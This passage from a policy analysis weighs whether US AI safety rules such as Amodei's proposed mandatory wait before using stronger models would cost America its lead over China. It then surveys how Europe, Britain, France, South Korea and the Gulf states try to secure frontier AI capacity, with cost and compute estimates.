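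In terms of the model, suppose a security rule also sets the rival back by *x* months. The lead then changes by

$$x - d(1-s)$$

A rule that delays American developers by one month would increase their lead if it delayed Chinese developers by more than half a month on top of the delay they share. It is uncertain whether a real rule would do so. Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation through a public chatbot or stop researchers from taking ideas with them when they change jobs. Developers also have their own reasons to protect their weights, although these evidently don't always lead to good security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems after it postponed its next model and moved staff to security.

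### Whether China would keep going

China's existing rules do little to restrict training, and no American law would bind DeepSeek, so Chinese developers would probably not slow down on their own. But Beijing's actions may depend partly on how it interprets American proposals.

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes commentators who saw little difference between Amodei and the politicians who opposed a slowdown, and thought both wanted to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called talk of runaway AI an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, warned against fear-mongering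 and called for open and inclusive development.

The newspaper is state-run and chose which experts to quote, and its article relies on the misleading 2.7% performance gap. Ma also predicted that no company would actually slow down, but Anthropic postponed its next model within three months. Still, the commentators had a point, because a Chinese official could easily read Amodei's position as a plan to slow China first. He combined the call for a slowdown with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down as well.

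A large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a 2025 FP Analytics warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American development before the advantage became permanent. A conflict over Taiwan would cut off TSMC's chips and do far more damage to American AI than a testing law.

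Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An agreement to slow development would need channels like this, though a hotline doesn't slow anyone down by itself. Astral Codex Ten notes that China is also debating whether it can prioritize safety while racing America, and suggests that American restraint might strengthen the side that favors safety.

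### What losing the lead would cost

The race argument also assumes that losing the lead would do more harm than a rule would prevent. Amodei largely agrees that losing it would be dangerous. The September essay warns that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run risks that American companies try to prevent, and could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

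Bauschard accepts that the United States needs strong AI for its defense but calls this reasoning incomplete. Different countries may lead in AI test scores, cyberattacks, robotics and the number of factories that use AI. A better model doesn't supply the minerals, factories and trained crews that a drone fleet needs. A Chinese system that could disable American weapons, with no American defense against it, would be a serious strategic advantage, unlike a slightly higher test score that lasts until the next American release.

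ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* adds that economies and armies take a long time to reorganize around a new technology. If AI changes national power only after ten years or more, a lead of a few months at the frontier in 2026 matters little, and how widely a country uses the technology matters more. This objection is much weaker if AI soon takes over AI research. A three-month lead could then equal several years of progress at today's pace, and the follower might never catch up.

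A rule can be worthwhile even if losing the lead would be disastrous, because it may make that loss only slightly more likely. Suppose losing the lead is ten times as bad as a domestic AI catastrophe. A rule that raises the chance of losing the lead by 0.1 percentage points is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than one percentage point. A long mandatory pause would have to lower that chance by much more, because it would put the lead at greater risk.

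### Rules that pay off whatever China does

In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) argues that American AI regulation can make sense even before China regulates. He compares it to the Clean Air Act, which nobody would postpone until China passed its own, because Americans breathe the cleaner air whatever China does. Similarly, AI companies already face American law on fraud, libel and trespass, and few people would suspend it until Chinese companies faced the same liability. Sunstein imagines a commission that builds on such law to protect, for example, property and cybersecurity.

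This argument is strong for rules against harm that starts and ends in the United States, but weaker for harm that crosses borders. If a Chinese open-weight model can help someone build a weapon, an American rule that stops American models from helping removes only part of the danger. Matt Reardon made a related objection in a reply to the essay, arguing that the current debate is mostly about rules strong enough to protect against existential risks, and that these would restrict the same work that could decide the race.

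Under Sunstein's conditions, the commission should guard against serious domestic risks without stifling desirable innovation or endangering American interests. A supporter of the race argument could accept these conditions and still object that a mandatory wait endangers American interests.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further and argues that giving up safety rules would not bring security even when countries are rivals. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, considers three promises of deregulation false: that it creates a lasting lead, speeds up innovation, and makes the country safer.

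Abiri argues that a lead would not last because capabilities spread within months, so a country would trade permanent safety for a temporary advantage. An individual model's advantage does fade quickly, but American developers have stayed ahead by releasing better ones. Fast imitation makes speed less valuable, but it also means that a leader who stops has only a few months before others catch up.

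The evidence that regulation often helps innovation is weaker for AI, because much of the research Abiri draws on concerns environmental rules, and the studies of European privacy law found fewer venture deals, at least for a time. The third point is the most persuasive. If each country drops its safeguards because the other might, both end up with more cyberattacks, wider access to biological weapons and systems that neither can control. Each would be better off if both kept their rules. That is a reason to negotiate, but it leaves open what a government should do if the other side refuses.

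### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's September plan tried to slow AI development by no more than the American lead allowed. It had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier developer with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to allow immediately. Second, developers in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. That month, the New York State Assembly (2026) similarly asked developers to jointly negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify.

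The November essay proposed a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarizes it, developers would assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. The government or licensed testers could block releases and even internal training. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and capability thresholds would hold back models whose safety had not kept up. Most unusually, developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days.

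Such a wait would probably delay development by less than its full length, because people and older models would keep working. Suppose AI help makes research *a* times as fast, and that a wait of *w* days removed all of that help. The delay would be

$$d = w\left(1 - \frac{1}{a}\right)$$

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. If the speedup were exactly double, a 90-day wait would set a developer back 45 days. A six-month lead would then last four generations, or eight if the rival shared half the delay. If AI made research five times as fast, the same wait would set the developer back 72 days, so the rule would cause a greater setback as recursive self-improvement became more dangerous.

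Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" and reports that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. These steps hardly affect the US lead, because OpenAI and Google can continue, but they put Anthropic's own lead at risk. That may be why it chose 14 days for itself while asking for 60 to 90 days in a law that would also bind its American competitors.

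Bauschard reports Amodei's position as being that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. A lead of six to twelve months would allow a delay of a year at most, while Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to work on safety. The model allows a longer delay because China would also lose some time. The maximum is *L*/(1 − *s*), where *L* is the United States' lead and *s* is China's delay as a fraction of the American delay. If China loses half as much time as the United States, the maximum is 12 to 24 months.

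In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States was serious. If China still insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. If Lifland is right about the time needed, American law alone could not provide enough.

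### Who gains from a slower frontier

Amodei's critics also suspect regulatory capture. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks who would benefit most from the proposed rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slower race. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, which is roughly what Johnson proposed. Amodei's November plan would end that self-policing.

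In October, former White House adviser David Sacks warned that a bill written by Anthropic would treat every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model and eventually cover much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). His criticism of the threshold is fair, since a well-funded start-up can afford a $14 million training run of that size.

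The waiting period, by contrast, would restrict the leading developer first and give American competitors time to catch up, because it applies when a company has a model much stronger than the ones before it. A company that wanted only to protect its position would have little reason to ask for it. The measures against China fit the accusation better, because tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would weaken Anthropic's cheaper Chinese competitors without slowing Anthropic.

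## What other countries have tried in order to gain frontier AI capacity

Most governments depend on American or Chinese developers for frontier AI and can lose access quickly, as happened when an American order cut off Fable 5 in June 2026. Some have responded by building public computing centers, backing a national developer or hosting foreign data centers. Others pool money with allies or run open-weight models on their own servers. These strategies cost from a few million dollars to hundreds of billions, and only some of them could produce a frontier model.

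### Running models at home

Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish between training a frontier model and controlling how a country uses one. They see no country besides the United States and China on a credible path to training models at the leaders' pace, but they think even states with little AI capability can adopt the forms of control listed in the table.

| What a country controls | What it needs | Approximate cost | What it guards against |
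|---|---|---|---|
| Running models | Its own servers for government and essential services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
| Data and deployment | Laws on where data go, and power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Foreigners seeing sensitive data |
| Models for national languages | Further training of an open-weight model | Under $10 million per model | Global developers ignoring local needs |
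| Testing and skills | Independent testers and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use the technology |

Open-weight models make the first of these possible, because a government can store a copy that no foreign government can switch off, though it still needs enough machines to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill 35 chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64. At $2 an hour per chip, 64 chips cost about $1.1 million a year, and a hundred such groups, enough for many government offices, would cost about $112 million.

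Kimi K3 was good at hacking tasks, which matter for a country's cyber defense, but clearly behind the frontier. In a joint British and American test, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. However, much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts, does not need a frontier model.

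A locally hosted open-weight model may already be good enough for ordinary commercial work. The German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with Chinese open-weight models on European servers and halved its costs, according to TOP创新区研究院 (2026), a Chinese research group, in *造，还是投降？欧洲的AI路在何方？* ("Build or surrender? Where is Europe's AI headed?"). But Ecosia has no control over whether Moonshot or Alibaba publishes the next version, and in July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and regularly practice switching to them.

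### Public computing centers

The European Union wants to help developers that cannot afford a data center. In late July 2026, the European Commission launched a €30 billion plan for seven "gigafactories", or very large AI computing centers, the Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reports in *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* ("Von der Leyen wants to stop chasing China and America, and EU companies object"). An earlier version of the plan had four or five centers with about 100,000 chips each. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of that size costs $3 billion to $5 billion, so the new budget, about €4.3 billion ($4.9 billion) per center, is roughly enough for seven.

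One gigafactory could train a very large model if a single developer had all of it. With 100,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{100{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}$$

If the operator divided the chips equally among 200 start-ups, each would need almost 16 years for the same run, so the allocation rules matter at least as much as the number of chips. Giving one company a whole center for a month would be hard to defend to taxpayers in 27 countries. Many small allocations would help researchers and application developers but would not produce a frontier model.

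The plan is too new to have delivered any capacity, and electricity could still hold it back. European industrial power costs about twice as much as American power. If the difference is €70 per megawatt-hour, a 150-megawatt center pays an extra €92 million a year, which over five years adds up to about 11% of its construction cost. A company could absorb that, but a long wait for a grid connection might leave it with outdated chips. According to von der Leyen's *State of the Union 2026 Address*, Europe added 80 gigawatts of renewable power last year and has six times as much waiting to be connected. Gigafactories could also stand partly idle, as many of China's local data centers did, if governments choose sites for political reasons.

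Britain has moved faster, but on a much smaller scale. Its public AI capacity grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025, largely because of the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. The government plans to spend £2 billion on a twentyfold expansion by 2030, and British companies are training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI. But Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

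### European plans and American totals in gigawatts

Europe and the United States use mostly the same chips, so gigawatts are a fair way to compare their AI capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of an online scenario about Europe's decline, estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centers at the start of 2026 and will have about 370 in 2031. It estimates that Europe has about 5% of the current total and will have about 21 gigawatts in 2031 if companies build most of what they have announced. The American share in 2031 is a little under 70%, and the table assumes that it is about 70% today.

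| | Europe | United States | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 1.5 GW | about 21 GW | 14-fold |
| 2031, current plans | 21 GW | about 250 GW | 12-fold |
| 2031, if Europe reaches a 15% share | 56 GW | about 220 GW | 4-fold |

On current plans, Europe would have about as much AI capacity in 2031 as the United States had at the start of 2026. These figures count data centers by location, so they include American-owned centers in Europe.

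The seven gigafactories would add little to the European total. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that 100,000 chips need 130 to 180 megawatts, so 700,000 would need

$$7 \times (0.13\ \text{to}\ 0.18) \approx 0.9\ \text{to}\ 1.3\ \text{GW}$$

That is about 5% of current American capacity and less than 1% of the total expected for 2031. If the gigafactories reserve their chips for European developers, they may still be more useful to those developers than a larger center that rents to the highest bidder.

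### Backing a national developer

France has instead concentrated its support on Mistral, a company that already knows how to train models. The state investment bank Bpifrance, the Emirati fund MGX, Nvidia and Mistral plan a campus near Paris that would open by 2028 and reach 1.4 gigawatts in 2030, according to the newsletter *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance*. The partners have announced about €8.5 billion. At the $40 billion per gigawatt that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the full campus would cost $56 billion, about six times as much.

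In October 2026, the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The release moved France into third place among countries, behind the United States and China (Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*), though Saillofest found the publicity more spectacular than the technology. By early December, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index, so if France was still third, Mistral was at least that far behind.

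Three days after the release, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the company would catch up with the American leaders within months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). That is hard to believe, because the €3 billion or so that Mistral raised in September, at a valuation of €21 billion, would cover roughly one month of Anthropic's spending on compute. Mistral could come closer with better algorithms, but Anthropic has those too.

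South Korea is making several teams compete for government support rather than backing a single company. In August 2025 its science ministry picked five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, Upstage and NC AI, and promised them chips, data and other support worth about 530 billion won ($390 million). The ministry tests the teams regularly and drops the weakest. The goal is a model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's best.

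A contest keeps the government from spending all its money on one bad choice and gives officials a reason to stop funding a failing team, but it also divides a small budget. Split equally, $390 million gives each team $78 million, about half the cost of one training run of 10²⁶ operations. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated NC AI and Naver, the latter because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Eliminating Naver enforced the goal of independence but removed one of the country's most experienced developers for using open technology that most start-ups would use.

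### Hosting other countries' data centers

The Gulf states offer American companies cheap energy, land and capital in return for chips and a place in the industry. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has produced the Falcon family of open-weight models and has an agreement with the US government for a five-gigawatt data center campus. Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN plans to invest more than $100 billion and build 2.2 gigawatts of data centers.

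In return for American cooperation, the Emirates not only paid money but also accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China. They still depend on American chips. A host country could threaten to cut a data center's power, but if it did so, it would lose the rent and probably its chip supply. Its share of world capacity may also be too small for the threat to matter much. The largest sites announced in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia total 8.5 gigawatts, about 2% of the worldwide capacity that Europe 2031 projects for 2031.

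Hosting data centers gives a country experienced operators and servers on which it might run other models in an emergency. Kenya hopes to gain some of these benefits with geothermal power and foreign partners, on a far smaller budget. Hosting does not create a frontier developer, because the researchers, the models and most of the profits can stay in California.

### Pooling among allies

Countries that cannot afford a frontier developer alone could try to share one. To match the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, ten countries would each have to pay $5 billion a year, more than all private AI investment in France in 2025. They would also have to agree on who runs the company, where it builds and who gets the model first.

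European governments already pool money for supercomputers. In June 2026, the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to train an open-weight model in all 24 official EU languages that should have at least 400 billion parameters. Supporting these languages serves a clear public purpose, since American developers may neglect Maltese or Estonian, but it doesn't make the model a competitor to Claude. TOP创新区研究院 cites as an unpromising precedent Gaia-X, a European cloud project run by committee that most observers think fell far short of its goals.

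Partnerships with a narrower aim require countries to agree on less. The Emirates are paying for a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. This gives India capacity it might not have bought itself, but makes it dependent on Emirati money and American chips. Countries could also usefully pool model testing, because all of them can use one country's results at almost no extra cost. Von der Leyen has proposed working with Canada and Britain on model evaluation and early warnings.

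### Should Europe build frontier models or buy them?

The June order set off an argument in Europe about how much dependence is tolerable. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said of Europe, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the greatest value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) points out that a year earlier she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists health, transport, farming, manufacturing and defense among the fields where the Commission wants to promote industrial AI.

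Low use of AI is the best argument for this position. Only 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, ranging from 42% in Denmark to about 5% in Romania. A Romanian manufacturer that has never used AI could gain a lot from a year-old model. Max Junestrand, whose Swedish company Legora sells legal AI built on other companies' models, also considers a competitive European frontier laboratory unrealistic. He concedes that getting new models later than Americans do is a disadvantage.

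The policy's weakness is that if it succeeds and hospitals and factories rely on American models, another cutoff like the June order would hurt them far more than it would today. Soares and Jahangir quote Nicole Lemke of interface, a think tank, as saying that Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its advantages in applied AI.

Mensch replied to such views in an October essay, "Build or surrender", summarized in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He argues that the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. Europe already pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year, and he expects the same to happen with AI. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agrees, noting that at software companies, money that once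 went to engineers' salaries now goes to AI models.

Satellite navigation offers some support for Mensch's argument. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate, and Europe later built its own system, Galileo, although GPS was free and belonged to an ally. Galileo was late and over budget, but Europeans no longer depend on American decisions for navigation. A European AI model might likewise be worth having even if it ranked second or third, because it would give buyers an alternative, and building it would train people who could start other companies.

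But a satellite system stays useful for many years, while a model falls behind within months, so Europe would have to keep paying for new ones. Mensch also runs the company most likely to receive the money. The €260 billion covers all kinds of cloud services and software, most of which a frontier model would not replace. Ecosia's switch also suggests that European customers won't necessarily pay extra for a European model. Mensch told EU leaders in November that Europe has the talent and needs speed, capital and coordination (Guancha). Capital is the hardest of these to supply at the scale his American rivals have.

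Europe 2031 prioritizes compute, and proposes raising Europe's share of the world's AI compute to 15% by 2031. It argues that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share. It proposes offering American cloud companies energy and faster permits in return for building in Europe and guaranteeing access to frontier models. This could work sooner than creating a European competitor to OpenAI, since the companies already have the money and want more sites. In an emergency, Europeans might also be able to run open-weight models on the servers.

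The guarantee is the weak part of the plan, because an American company cannot promise to disobey American law. The June order applied to Anthropic itself, so customers lost the models on every cloud platform at once, wherever the servers were. A promise from Washington would be worth more, especially if it included published criteria for restrictions and exceptions for allies, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. Europe has some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips. The plan's expansion from 21 to 56 gigawatts, at $40 billion per gigawatt, would also cost about $1.4 trillion, though private companies would pay much of it.

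Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, proposes using Europe's factories as a bargaining chip. He admits that many dull national strategies use industrial AI as a slogan, but he defends a version in which American companies provide the models and European companies provide the factories. According to Caffarra (2026), who opposes the bargain in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, data would stay on local servers and Europe would receive a share of the profits. The idea has some logic because American developers cannot get decades of experience in running a chemical plant from the public web. However, thousands of private companies own that knowledge, and a government can hardly threaten to withhold it if each company can sign its own contract.

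Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, thinks the bargain would make Europe dependent even if the first contract were fair. Profits go to the side with better alternatives, and a factory loses its alternatives once it has built its processes around one supplier's model. Suppose an American model is worth €100 million a year to a manufacturer and an open-weight model €60 million. If the two sides split the difference evenly, the manufacturer keeps

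$$60 + \frac{100-60}{2} = 80$$

and pays €20 million. If switching later costs the equivalent of €50 million a year, the open-weight alternative is worth only €10 million. The same rule then leaves the manufacturer with

$$10 + \frac{100-10}{2} = 55$$

and the supplier can charge €45 million. Caffarra also notes that Europeans once expected fair terms from app stores and search engines, and were disappointed.

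Her argument depends on high switching costs, but she also points out that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with the best American ones and that European companies are adopting them. This suggests that a careful manufacturer could keep a second model ready, since it has many to choose from, whereas there are only two major app stores. However, most of the alternatives she has in mind are Chinese, so adopting them would replace some of Europe's dependence on the United States with dependence on China.

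By November the Commission wanted to combine several approaches. Arriving at a summit in Dublin, von der Leyen still stressed the value of Europe's manufacturing data (B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026)). After the meeting, she said Europe needed €500 billion for purposes including computing power and leading models of its own, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). The money would come from private investors and the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028. If all of it went into data centers, it would pay for about 14 gigawatts, less than half of what Europe 2031 proposes adding, and leave nothing for training models.
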